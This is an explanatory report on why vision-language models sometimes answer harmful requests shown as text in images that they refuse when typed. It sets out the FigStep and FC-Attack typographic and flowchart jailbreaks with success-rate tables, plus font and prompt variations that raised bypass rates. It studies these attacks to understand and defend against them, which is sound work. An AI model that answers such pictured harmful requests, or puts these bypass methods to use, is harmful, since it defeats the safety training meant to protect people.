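# Why safety training on text does not fully cover text shown in images

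## How vision-language models take in text and learn to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to read receipts, explain diagrams or check photographed forms. Developers train the models to decline harmful requests, mostly using examples of typed text, which reaches the model as text tokens. The same words can also arrive as pictured text, which reaches the model as pixels in a screenshot, photograph or drawing. Some models decline a typed request but answer it when the user sends it as a picture. Several models from 2026 decline plainly pictured requests about as often as typed ones, but others do not.

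### Two paths into one network

Vision-language models can take in text by two paths. A sentence such as "Please water the ferns on Friday" can be typed into the prompt or shown in an image.

When a user types the sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This one might have eight, counting the full stop and a split in "ferns". Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a long list of values) in a table. The word "Friday" always gets the same row. The eight vectors enter the network in order, and in each layer every position draws on the positions before it, a process called attention.

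Now suppose the user sends a screenshot of the sentence instead. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL handles images. A separate network, the vision encoder, splits the picture into patches at steps of 14 pixels, so a strip 560 pixels wide and 56 high yields 40 by 4 patches, or 160. The encoder turns each patch into a set of features. A small two-layer network, the merger, then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of the same length as a text vector, so the strip becomes 40 vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these as entering the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

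From that point on, typed and pictured words pass through the same layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a single stream of attention that both kinds of token share. But their vectors differ. A typed word can only produce rows from the embedding table, which the network processed constantly while it learned language. A pictured word's vectors don't come from the table, and they change with the typeface, the letter size and the position of the patch boundaries. One 28-pixel block may hold the end of one letter and the start of the next. The merger ensures that these vectors have the right length, but only training can give them the right meaning for the layers that follow.

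The model does not turn the picture into typed text unless someone asks it to write the words out first. Researchers call this step transcription, and a separate tool can also do it.

Vision-language models commonly feed the output of a vision encoder into a language model, though the details vary. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from three families in *Reading, Not Thinking*, and all six use this design. In the newer Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder also sends features from three of its own levels directly into the first three layers of the language model. Words in an image therefore enter the language model at several depths, while typed words enter at one.

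### Adding vision late or early

Developers can add vision to a finished language model, or they can mix images and text from the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns by predicting what comes next in a huge body of data. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls the first approach late fusion and the second early fusion. Other researchers call the resulting models adapted and natively multimodal, respectively.

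In the simplest form of late fusion, the language model does not change. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes *LLaVA*-style systems as passing image features through a thin projector into a language model with frozen weights. Qwen3-VL also started from a finished language model, but its developers first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then unfroze all the weights and trained on roughly 2.1 trillion more. The term "adapted" covers both approaches, so the label alone gives little idea of how far the language model has adjusted to images.

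The field has been moving toward early fusion, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Gemini and Llama 4 among the examples. Text and images still enter these models by separate paths. Qwen3.5 trained on interleaved text, images and video, yet it still has a vision encoder that converts a picture into visual tokens and inserts them among the text tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains. Early fusion exposes the later layers to both kinds of token while those layers are still forming.

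Liew and colleagues estimated, in small models, how much training on a token of plain text improved the prediction of other material. For web documents that mix text and pictures, a text token helped as much as about 1.34 tokens of the documents themselves. For image captions, it helped only as much as 0.013 of a caption token. These figures measure prediction rather than refusal, so they can't establish anything about safety, but they give reason to doubt that what a model learns from text will carry over to every kind of image.

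### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained model continues the text it is given, and it will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals, and adjust its weights to make each word of those answers more likely. They then train it on preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers may train the main model directly on these pairs, or they may fit a reward model that predicts the preferences and use reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that score highly.

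The same order works for images. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a project on safety data for vision-language models, begins with supervised tuning on examples that include images and then optimises on preferences. The method does not require typed text, and typed examples dominate mostly for practical reasons.

A vision-language model made by adding vision to a finished chat model inherits that model's refusals, at least for typed requests. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this goes in three open models. They collected photographs of harmful subjects, had a model write a caption for each, and compared the responses to photograph and caption. For guns, the text-only Qwen-7B-Chat resisted 86.4 percent of the captions, and Qwen-VL-Chat, built on the same language model, resisted 86.9 percent. Qwen-VL-Chat resisted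 only 5.7 percent of the photographs. Adding vision had left the refusals for text almost intact, but they barely extended to images. The models are now old and the pictures showed objects, not words, so the size of that drop is weak evidence of how models in 2026 handle text shown in images.

The other reason is cost. Good refusal training also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, because without them a model starts to over-refuse, meaning it declines requests it should answer. An annotator can label such requests fairly quickly when they are only text, but when they include an image, the right label depends on the picture and words together. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) describes this labelling as expensive and difficult to scale, and Xu and colleagues say the same about multimodal safety data in general.

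Vision-language models can still train on many images after pretraining. Two thirds of the roughly 1.2 million examples in Qwen3-VL's supervised tuning contain images or video. The developers discarded question-and-answer pairs that could generate harmful content, which keeps bad answers out of the data but does not teach the model to refuse. A later stage, which transfers skills from a stronger model, used text only.

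OpenAI took more care with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the company started with its existing text-only refusal data, used GPT-4 to pick out the most harmful phrases, and replaced them with pictures of the things they named. Even the training examples with images were therefore adapted from typed ones. After this training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice in internal tests. For words inside images, OpenAI tested screenshots of known text attacks and added a separate tool that transcribed the text in each image and scored it for harm. A commercial chatbot's refusal may therefore come from a filter around the model rather than the model's own training, which matters when interpreting tests of hosted products.

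### Abilities that outrun safety training

The standard account of why refusal might miss a whole class of inputs comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates most vision-language chatbots. Wei et al. observed that pretraining uses larger and more varied data than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. When such an ability lets the model follow a request but its refusal training does not carry over, the model responds without the usual caution. Wei et al. named this mismatched generalisation.

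The main example from Wei and colleagues was Base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters and digits. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 3 percent in plain English and 34 percent in the most effective Base64 version. Claude v1.3 went from 0 to 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3 percent because it could not interpret the encoded prompts. The researchers concluded that greater ability can create a vulnerability that a weaker model does not have. That Base64 version also asked for an encoded answer. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4's figure fell to 9 percent and Claude's to zero, so the unfamiliar input explained only part of the effect.

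*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this idea as overfitting, in which safety mechanisms learned from limited data stay close to the patterns in that data.

Text in images fits this description well. Qwen3-VL's pretraining included tens of millions of examples of reading text in images, as well as practice converting flowcharts into code or markup. If nearly all of a model's refusal examples are typed, the model can read text in forms that its safety training does not cover. This is a reason to expect a gap, but it does not explain one, since people can apply what they learn about right and wrong to handwriting without separate instruction. Wei and colleagues had to test their hypothesis without access to the companies' unpublished training data, and the hypothesis does not specify what fails to carry over.

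### Attacks with pictured text

A typographic attack is an attempt to change a model's behaviour with words placed in an image. In the work relevant to this report, the words are usually a harmful request from the user. *FigStep* (2023) is an early example. A flowchart attack is a typographic attack that spreads the harmful content over the boxes and arrows of a diagram, so the model has to assemble the request as well as read it. Researchers usually report either an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a given test, or a refusal rate, which is the share it declines.

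Both differ from a similar-looking case, in which an innocent user shows a model a web page or photograph where somebody else has hidden an instruction. OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" for instructions that attackers place in web content to override what the model should do. Because the user wants something legitimate, the model should ignore the hidden instruction and continue with the user's task. If the user is the one asking for harm, the model fails by continuing.

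Guarding against one of these problems may worsen the other. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from the first edition of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour: by default, a model must treat instructions in images and attached files as information, not commands. This is a sensible protection against planted instructions, but it could conceivably also teach a model to treat a harmful request that a user puts in an image as material to work on instead of recognising and declining it.

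### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why a model declines a typed request but answers the same request shown in an image. They can be true together, and different models may need different explanations, so a single attack success rate is little help in telling which ones apply.

The channel explanation is that refusal depends on features of text tokens, not on what they mean. A model that refuses this way could still look perfectly safe in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons, and if every harmful example is typed, the examples cannot show whether the model is responding to the tokens or to their meaning. If this explanation is right, the model should answer harmful requests in images even when it can transcribe them without error, and a sharper image should not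 make it more likely to refuse. Having it transcribe the image before answering should restore refusal, because the request then appears as text tokens.

According to the recoding explanation, refusal depends on a request's meaning, but the model extracts that meaning from pictured text late, weakly or in altered form. Xu and colleagues favour an explanation of this type for photographs. Transcribing the text should help under both the recoding and channel explanations, so its success cannot distinguish them, but graded effects can. If the recoding explanation is right, models should refuse harmful requests more often when the lettering is clearer or the encoder is better, and a pictured request should move the network's internal states only part of the way along the direction that governs refusal in text models. Bringing those states closer to the ones the same request produces when typed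 should close the gap, even without new examples of refusal.

According to the threshold explanation, attaching any image changes how harmful a request must seem before the model declines it, whatever the image shows and whatever words it contains. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* by typing the request and attaching a blank picture. If the explanation is right, refusals of harmful and harmless requests should move in the same direction, possibly up. A model that became stricter with every image would be safer against typographic attacks but would also refuse more harmless requests.

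Finally, the task explanation is that an image changes what the model is being asked to do. Users mostly send images for a model to read, describe or complete, and the model may treat a harmful request in an image the same way. This resembles the other weakness that Wei and colleagues identified, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions outweighs training to refuse. If this explanation is right, the typed words around an image should matter a great deal. With the image held fixed, asking the model to judge the request should produce more refusals than asking it to fill in the missing parts. Refusals should also fall when someone types out the harmful text and sets the same reading or completion exercise without an image.

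## What dual-route models of reading predict

The four explanations differ on what happens to a request between the image and the model's answer. Psychologists who study human reading have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Children understand speech before they can read, so print has to connect with a language system that already works. In dual-route models, readers get from print to speech in two ways, by looking up whole words they know and by turning letters into sounds.

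### How the dual-route cascaded model reads a word

Max Coltheart and colleagues built this idea into a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model, and described it in *DRC* (2001). The program turns a printed string of letters into a pronunciation. Both routes share their first steps, in which units for visual features activate units for letters. Activation then flows from the letters along both routes at once, and the routes meet again at units for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

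The lexical route looks up whole words. The letters activate an entry in a store of known spellings, which activates the matching entry in a store of known pronunciations, which activates the phonemes. The nonlexical route bypasses both stores and works through the string from left to right, applying rules that link each grapheme (a letter or group of letters that spells one sound) to a phoneme.

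For the word "mint", the lexical route finds the stored pronunciation, with the vowel of "pin", and the other route's rules give the same vowel. Both routes activate the same phoneme units, so the program responds quickly.

"Pint" breaks the rules. The lexical route supplies the vowel of "pine", but the nonlexical route produces something that rhymes with "mint", so two vowels compete for the same position. Activation from the lexical route reaches the phonemes on the fourth cycle of processing. The rules start on the tenth cycle and take in another letter only every 17 cycles, so they don't reach the "i" until about cycle 28. By then the correct vowel is usually more active. The program responds once the phonemes reach a set level of activation, and the conflict delays the response without changing it. Besner, O'Malley and Robidoux (2010) describe the same delay in people, who read words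 like "pint" more slowly than words like "mint" and often less accurately.

A made-up string such as "rint" has no entry in either store. It weakly activates similar words, including "mint" and "hint", but only the rules can supply a complete pronunciation.

"Cascaded" means that each level passes on activation without waiting to finish its own processing. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, compare this to water running down a flight of stairs. In 1977 the psychologist Jonathan Baron compared the two routes to two hoses filling one bucket, where even the weaker hose adds water. This is a better picture than the race people sometimes describe. In a race, readers would mispronounce "pint" whenever the rules finished first, but they usually pronounce it correctly, only more slowly.

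The program's routes must be carefully balanced. If the lexical route is too strong, the program misreads nonwords, and if it is too weak, the program pronounces irregular words by the rules. With suitable settings, the program reproduces many details of human reading times. An irregular spelling at the start of a word, as in "chef", slows both people and the program more than one near the end, as in "crow", because the lexical route has had less time to build up the correct pronunciation.

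### When one route fails

If the routes are separate, brain damage should sometimes impair one and spare the other. In surface dyslexia, people who once read normally begin to misread irregular words but still read regular words and nonwords well. *Frequency and Consistency Effects in a Pure Surface Dyslexic Patient* (Patterson and Behrmann, 1997) gives typical errors, such as pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint" and "broad" to rhyme with "road". Errors are most common on rare irregular words. One patient, K.T., correctly read 47 percent of common irregular words and 26 percent of rare ones, yet read nonwords perfectly. On the dual-route account, K.T. had lost much of the lexical route and relied on the rules instead.

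Phonological dyslexia is the reverse. *Is Developmental Dyslexia Due to a Visual and Not a Phonological Impairment?* describes a patient from 1979 who could read real words but was very poor at reading pseudowords, which are nonwords that could pass for real words. He could still identify the letters in a nonword and compare pseudowords by eye, so his difficulty was in converting pseudowords to sound.

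Either disorder alone would be weak evidence for two routes. Pseudowords might be harder than words, so any damage to a single system could affect them first. But that wouldn't explain the patients who read pseudowords well and fail on words. Psychologists call this pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation. In Coltheart and colleagues' program, slowing access to the store of spellings produced errors like those of surface dyslexia, and slowing the rules produced errors like those of phonological dyslexia.

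Surgeons have also produced the pattern for a few seconds at a time. In *White matter disconnectivity fingerprints causally linked to dissociated forms of alexia*, Ng, Moritz-Gasser and colleagues (2021) applied small electric currents to nerve fibres in 25 awake patients during tumour surgery. At four sites, the current disrupted reading of pseudowords but not real words. At 16, it made patients misread irregular words. At seven, patients could not read any kind of word, although they could still speak, which is consistent with an early stage that both routes need. Only four sites support the pseudoword half of the dissociation, but the brain has no time to reorganise in a few seconds, whereas it may do so in the years after an injury.

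A larger study, *Dissecting the Sublexical Route for Reading* (Dyslin, DeMarco and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 64 people with strokes and 71 without read 200 words and 60 pseudowords aloud. Damage to the side of the left temporal lobe was associated with relatively poor reading of words, while damage to frontal and parietal areas was associated with poor reading of pseudowords.

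### Learned connections in place of rules

The main rival to dual-route models, the triangle model, has no rules and no entries for individual words. It is a neural network with units for spelling, sound and meaning, and training sets the strength of the connections among them. According to Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) in *The reading brain*, the connections from spelling to sound learn regular patterns and come to handle most unfamiliar strings, while words with unusual spellings depend more on a path through meaning. The network gives "pint" the right vowel partly because it also activates the word's meaning, a measure of beer.

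On this account, surface dyslexia results from losing the support that word meanings give to reading. M.P., the patient in Patterson and Behrmann's study, fits this account. A vehicle hit her when she was 59. When asked to match a spoken word to one of five pictures, she got 12 of 40 right, which is close to chance.

Patterson and Behrmann used the reading of a patient, M.P., to compare the two models. Under the dual-route model's rules, "spook" is regular and "hook" is irregular, and similar words such as "book" and "look" should have little effect on how either is read. In the triangle model, every similar word affects pronunciation. M.P.'s pronunciations depended on how consistently similar spellings are pronounced in English, for regular words, irregular words and nonwords alike. This result favours learned connections, but not decisively, because the dual-route cascaded model also activates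 similar words to some extent. Behrmann had earlier attributed M.P.'s errors to lost spellings. Dyslin and colleagues also found that people with and without strokes read "bink", which shares its ending with "sink", more accurately than "dofe", whose ending no English word has.

Other patients are harder for the triangle model to explain. Some people with severe damage to word meaning still read irregular words accurately. Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, argues from such cases that spelling, sound and meaning must occupy separate stores. Some versions of the model also trace phonological dyslexia to a general problem with speech sounds. But *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* describes a patient, H.B., who had this problem yet read nonwords normally.

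Both models have two paths from print to speech, and the triangle model's creators called it a dual-route model themselves. The models differ in what the paths contain and how people acquire them. The triangle model is more like a vision-language model, because both are networks that represent each word across many units and learn their connections from examples.

Hendrix, Ramscar and Baayen (2019), in *NDR_A_*, question whether reading aloud needs two routes. In their model, every string goes through stored words. A nonword has no entry, so it activates similar-looking words, which supply the sounds. This single route fitted human response times at least as well as the leading dual-route models, and adding a second route brought no improvement. Uneven performance on familiar and unfamiliar strings therefore does not establish that there are two routes. Likewise, a vision-language model that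 declines typed requests more often than pictured ones need not have two pathways, since a single pathway with uneven training could produce the same difference.

### From print to meaning

These predictions all concern pronunciation, but a model that refuses a request because of what it means also needs access to meaning. The dual-route cascaded model can't predict how that part works. Diagrams of it usually include a system for word meanings, but Robidoux and Besner note that no computational dual-route model had implemented one at the time of their paper.

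People can pronounce words without understanding them, and the reverse. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* reports on 16 people who had trouble retrieving spoken words and who read aloud like people with surface dyslexia. On two silent tests, one of recognising real words and one of understanding them, 14 of the 16 scored at least 93 percent, so they understood words that they mispronounced. Another patient, M.P., could pronounce regular words normally with very little idea of what they meant. Asking a vision-language model to transcribe the words in an image is equivalent to asking a person to read aloud, so even a perfect transcription can't establish that the meaning of the words reached whatever part of the network governs refusal.

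*Comparing and Validating Methods of Reading Instruction Using Behavioural and Neural Findings* (Taylor, Davis and Rastle, 2017) describes two paths from print to meaning that both families of model allow. On the indirect path, a reader converts print to sound and then uses the link between sound and meaning already known from speech. The direct path goes from the printed form to the meaning. Readers need something like it to tell "sail" from "sale", which sound the same. In an alphabet, a few dozen links between letters and sounds cover thousands of words, but on the direct path, knowing what "sail" means doesn't help a reader understand "snail".

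### Training one path and testing the other

Taylor and colleagues then tested what happens when people practise one of these links more than the other. They taught 24 English-speaking adults two invented languages of 24 words each. Participants first learned the spoken words and their meanings, which were familiar things such as animals and tools. They then learned to read the words over eight days, for about an hour and a half a day. One language used Hungarian runes and the other used Georgian letters. Each symbol always had the same sound, but the spelling of a word gave no clue to its meaning.

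For one language, participants did the print-to-sound exercises three times a day and the print-to-meaning exercises once, and for the other they did the reverse. The researchers varied which script, words and meanings went with each schedule, so none of these could explain a difference in the results.

Print-to-sound practice helped participants with both reading aloud and giving meanings. Through most of the training, they gave meanings as accurately in the sound-focused language as in the meaning-focused one, though more slowly, after a third as much direct practice. Taylor and colleagues then compared the first eight sessions of each task in each language, so that participants had practiced the task equally in both. Participants gave meanings more accurately in the sound-focused language in all eight sessions. The extra practice with meanings did not improve reading aloud in any of them.

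This comparison may be flawed because participants made their eight attempts at giving meanings over eight days in the sound-focused language, but within three days in the meaning-focused one. By the time they finished, they had therefore had more nights of sleep and more exposure to the words in the sound-focused language. But the test of reading aloud had the opposite imbalance, and it made no difference there, so time and exposure alone can't account for the result.

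A better explanation is that participants already knew what the spoken words meant, so learning to turn the symbols into sound also gave them the meaning. Practice at going straight from print to meaning strengthened a link that reading aloud did not need.

By the end, participants scored above 90 percent on both tasks in both languages, and in each language they did best at the task they had practised most. The carry-over helped early in learning, but with only 24 words to learn, the slower method caught up. Taylor and colleagues expect the advantage to last in a real language, where a few letters spell a nearly endless number of words. They tested literate adults on words with perfectly regular spelling, so the size of the effect may not be the same for children learning English.

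### Applying the comparison to vision-language models

Children understand speech before they learn to read. Similarly, a vision-language model often learns to refuse typed requests before it can process images, or in separate training. In this analogy, typed text corresponds to speech, text in images to print, and a text-like code to sound. The code consists of internal states similar to those the same words would produce if typed. Readers can get from print to meaning through sound, and the model might likewise convert a request in an image into this code, which could trigger refusal. But it might also answer without forming the code, and then any refusal that depends on it would not occur. This argument rests on a structural analogy, so it can suggest what to test in the models but can't replace the tests.

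The closest parallel in reading research is a version of the triangle model. Chang (2023), in *The influence of oral vocabulary knowledge on individual differences*, first trained networks to link the sounds and meanings of up to 6,000 words. She then froze those connections and taught the networks to read 6,229 words, much as some developers add vision to a language model with frozen weights. After the speech phase, the networks understood between 38.9 and 99.75 percent of spoken words, depending on how much training they had received. After the reading phase, all of them understood at least 91.5 percent of the printed words.

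The weaker networks could not have done this through sound, because their sound-to-meaning connections were poor and could no longer change. They must have learned to go directly from print to meaning. A network will not necessarily use an older route even when it has one, particularly when training on the new input rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them.

Suppose one of these networks had also learned, during the speech phase, to raise an alarm at certain words. If the alarm depended on the sound units, print that went directly to meaning would not trigger it, however well the network understood the print. This is a simple case of the failure described by the channel explanation. If the alarm depended on the meaning units, print could trigger it by either path, as long as the meaning arrived with enough strength. According to the recoding explanation, the meaning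 often arrives too weakly to do so.

The dual-route cascaded model shows how a signal could be strong enough to read but too weak to trigger refusal. Robidoux and Besner simulated faint print by weakening the model's connections between visual features and letters, and tested it on 138 words. The model took longer to read them, but it made no errors until the connections were down to 37 percent of their normal strength, when it made one. Reading can therefore stay accurate even when earlier stages are much weaker than normal. If refusal in a vision-language model depends on how strongly a meaning registers by a certain layer, the model might read a request in an image perfectly and still not refuse it.

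Reading research has less to offer on the threshold and task explanations. Robidoux and Besner discuss experiments in which adding nonwords to a list changed how print quality and word frequency combined to slow readers down, even though the words were the same. Their simulations could not reproduce the whole pattern. But these effects concern reading speed and have no real counterpart to a reader who understands a request and must decide whether to comply.

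### Where the comparison breaks

The most serious mismatch is in where the routes divide. In the dual-route model, both routes start from the same print, split after the reader identifies the letters, and rejoin at the stage that produces speech sounds. In a vision-language model, typed and pictured words start separately and then enter the same layers, so they share no letter-recognition stage. Typed and pictured text are therefore less like the lexical and nonlexical routes than like speech and print, which enter through the ear and the eye and meet in a common language system.

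In people, damage to early vision harms both reading routes, as the seven sites in the surgical study suggest. In a vision-language model, damage to the image encoder harms only text shown in images, while damage to later layers may harm typed text as well. Typed text never goes through the encoder, so it should survive encoder damage. An interesting result would have to show that damage to the layers both inputs use can harm one kind of text and spare the other.

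Researchers know that people have a code for sound, which readers can hear in their heads and psychologists can test with rhymes and words that sound alike. But it is an open question whether a given vision-language model forms a text-like code from pictured text, and the answer may vary by layer. A human reader can also wait for a slow signal, whereas a representation that forms in a late layer of a vision-language model cannot affect a refusal decision made in an earlier layer, at least until the model produces its next token and the layers run again.

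Finally, reading models describe how readers get meaning from text, but not how they decide whether to comply with a request. An AI model that understands a request shown in an image and complies instead of refusing would therefore not contradict any of these reading models.

### Three predictions

The comparison predicts that transcription should restore refusal. People use a similar method when whole-word recognition fails. Coltheart gives the example of a reader of *The Brothers Karamazov* who keeps track of Marfa Ignatyevna between chapters by silently pronouncing her name and remembering the sound. A transcript likewise gives a vision-language model the words in another form. In the strong form of the prediction, the refusal rate should rise to the rate for the same request typed from the start. If it rises less than that even though the transcript is accurate, something besides the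 form of the words is affecting the answer, such as the continued presence of the image or an instruction to complete what it shows. If it does not rise at all, the lack of a text-like code was probably not the problem.

Another prediction is that damage to one path should spare the other. If pictured text has its own path within the shared layers, researchers should be able to disable parts of that path and impair the network's reading of pictured text without affecting typed text. As with the dyslexias, this result alone would not be enough, because pictured text may simply be harder for the network, so that any disruption affects it first. A convincing case also needs parts whose loss harms typed text and spares pictured text. Researchers can run the same test on refusal. Parts that are necessary for refusing typed requests but not pictured ones would support the channel explanation, whereas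 parts necessary for both would suggest that refusal happens after the paths join.

The last prediction is that training should carry over only through stages that both paths share. If developers adjust only the vision encoder and merger, the model's answers to typed requests without images can't change, because those requests don't pass through either component. The effect of training on typed refusals is less certain. It can alter the shared layers, but it will help with pictured requests only if they activate the same features there as typed requests do. A model could therefore gain little even if both kinds of input pass through all the same layers.

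The experiment with invented alphabets suggests that training a vision-language model to represent pictured words more as it represents typed ones should carry over best. This is the remedy that follows from the recoding explanation, and it would need only harmless text. It is the equivalent of print-to-sound practice, which helped participants with meaning because it connected new symbols to words they already understood. Training the model to refuse particular pictured requests would be closer to the print-to-meaning exercises. It should work on requests like those in the training set, but there is less reason to expect refusals when the request or the format is new.

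## Attack studies with typographic and flowchart images

Much of the evidence that text in images can bypass refusal training comes from researchers who were trying to bypass it. Their studies can show that a given model has a weakness, but they are less useful for explaining it, because an attacker usually changes several things at once and keeps the combination that works.

### An early attack with unfinished text

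The attack in *FigStep* combines a picture with typed text. The picture shows a harmful request worded as the opening of an unfinished piece of writing. The typed text contains nothing harmful and instructs the model to complete that writing.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 500 harmful questions on ten topics and tested six open models on them. They tried each question five times, read the answers themselves, and counted a success if any answer was harmful. On average, the models answered 44.8 percent of the questions when they were typed and 82.5 percent under the attack.

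These averages combine models that behaved very differently. One version of MiniGPT4, an early open vision-language model, used Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had strict safety training for its time. That version's rate rose from 23.8 to 82.6 percent. Another version used an early release of Vicuna, a language model with much weaker safety training, and its rate rose only from 83.4 to 85.2 percent because it rarely refused to begin with. CogVLM had the largest rise, from 8.2 to 87.0 percent, but its starting rate was low because it handled questions without images poorly, not because it refused them. It often replied that the image did not contain the answer when there was no image.

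The results also varied by topic. Three of the ten topics involved expert advice, and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4 answered 67.3 percent of those questions when they were typed. On the other seven topics, it answered only 5.1 percent of typed questions but 76.9 percent under the attack, which means the attack eliminated most of its refusals there.

The researchers also compared their attack with five text-only attacks on this version of MiniGPT4, using 150 questions that it never answered in plain typed form. The best text-only attack succeeded on 52 percent of questions about illegal activity, 22 percent about hate speech and 54 percent about malware. FigStep reached 82, 38 and 86 percent. With ten rewordings of the typed instruction, it reached 100, 76 and 98 percent. The pictures contained the same harmful text, so the further gain came from the rewording or the additional tries.

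### The picture and the task

The researchers tested the parts of the attack separately on 50 questions to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered in at least one of five tries.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Whole completion task, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
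| Pictured question, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Pictured unfinished text, nothing typed | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| Pictured unfinished text, with a typed request to complete it | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Putting a plain question into a picture did not help the attacker with LLaVA, and with MiniGPT4 the attack succeeded on four more questions out of 50. These results fit poorly with the simplest form of the channel explanation, in which moving the words out of typed text should be enough. They fit the task explanation better, as does the finding that typing out the whole completion task nearly doubled the attack's success rate on LLaVA without any image. But moving the task's harmful text into a picture raised the rate from 60 to 92 percent in LLaVA and from 30 to 90 percent in MiniGPT4, so the task can't account for everything. The picture and the task together had a much larger effect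 than either had alone.

The low figures for plain pictured questions may not be due to refusals. The researchers measured the perplexity of the answers, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. LLaVA's answers had a perplexity of 58 for pictured questions, 18 for typed questions and 5 for the full attack, so some of its answers to pictured questions may have been garbled or off-topic. If so, the typed instruction to complete the text may have worked partly by showing the model what to do with the picture.

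The researchers then plotted the models' last-layer vectors, or embeddings, for harmful and harmless questions on a two-dimensional map. In LLaVA and MiniGPT4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when they were typed, even as part of the completion task, but overlapped in the full attack. In CogVLM they overlapped in every format, which the researchers tentatively attributed to how closely its visual and textual parts are connected.

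The overlap in LLaVA and MiniGPT4 fits the recoding explanation, since a pictured request seems to reach the last layer in a form that hardly registers as harmful. However, compressing thousands of dimensions into two can hide a difference that the network still uses. Separate groups don't guarantee refusal either. LLaVA answered 60 percent of the typed completion tasks, although that test covered more topics than the map did.

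### What a flowchart adds

A flowchart splits content over boxes, orders it with arrows, and presents a procedure that someone could fill out in more detail. In *FC-Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break 50 harmful requests into short steps and drew each set of steps as a flowchart in three arrangements. They then gave the flowcharts to the target model with harmless typed text requesting the details. The table shows attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. For flowcharts, a success means at least one of the three arrangements worked.

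| Model | Typed request | Typed request and steps | Flowchart with one step | Full flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 36 | 86 | 94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6 | 16 | 70 | 92 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0 | 0 | 88 | 90 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0 | 6 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Counting an attack as successful if any of three arrangements works inflates the flowchart figures, but not by enough to explain the gap. In the four most vulnerable models, a single arrangement of the full flowchart succeeded on 60 to 88 percent of requests.

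One-step flowcharts achieved most of the effect in those four models, even though a single step leaves little content to split and almost no order for arrows to show. Splitting and ordering therefore seem to matter less than showing the model a picture of a procedure and asking it to continue. Longer charts did help with LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4o, but they also give the model more of the harmful procedure to work from, so the gain may not come from the boxes. A chart with the same boxes and no arrows would be needed to isolate the effect of the arrows.

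Typing the steps without an image raised the attack's success rate on Gemini 1.5 from 2 to 36 percent. A half-finished procedure can evidently draw out an answer that a bare request does not, as the task explanation predicts. Typed steps had no effect on Qwen2-VL, where nearly all of the rise came with the picture. The attack also used a system prompt (background instructions to the model) that cast the model as a determined contestant playing for a large prize, so some of the success may be due to that wording rather than to the steps or the picture.

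A defence provides better evidence for the task explanation. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept the flowcharts unchanged but added a fixed defensive instruction to the typed text, the average attack success rate across the seven models fell from 58.6 to 6.9 percent. The models could thus decline most of these requests in image form when the accompanying typed text was different. The instruction also lowered their scores on harmless tasks, so it probably made them more cautious in general.

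The researchers also ran FigStep on the same seven models. It succeeded on 62 percent of requests with LLaVA-NeXT, 36 percent with Qwen2-VL and 30 percent with Gemini 1.5, and on no more than 2 percent with the others. Both attacks use pictured text and ask for a completion, but only the flowcharts contain steps. The contrast was most striking for InternVL-2.5, which answered none of the FigStep requests and 90 percent of the flowchart ones, so resistance to one format is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

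Finally, Zhang, Sun and colleagues redrew the flowcharts in five ornate fonts that people find hard to read. Claude 3.5 had answered 2 of the 50 requests (4 percent), but with the ornate fonts it answered between 4 and 14 (8 to 28 percent), depending on the font. The task explanation does not predict this rise, because the words and the task had not changed. The recoding explanation does, because ornate letters might remain readable but give a weaker signal of harm. But GPT-4o did no worse with any of the fonts, and the rates for the four most vulnerable models rose or fell by at most 6 percentage points. Claude is also a hosted product, and if a separate filter was transcribing the images, the fonts may have defeated that filter rather than the model. Legibility needs separate tests, such as those in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), which vary letter size and rotate the text.

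### Older attacks on 2026 models

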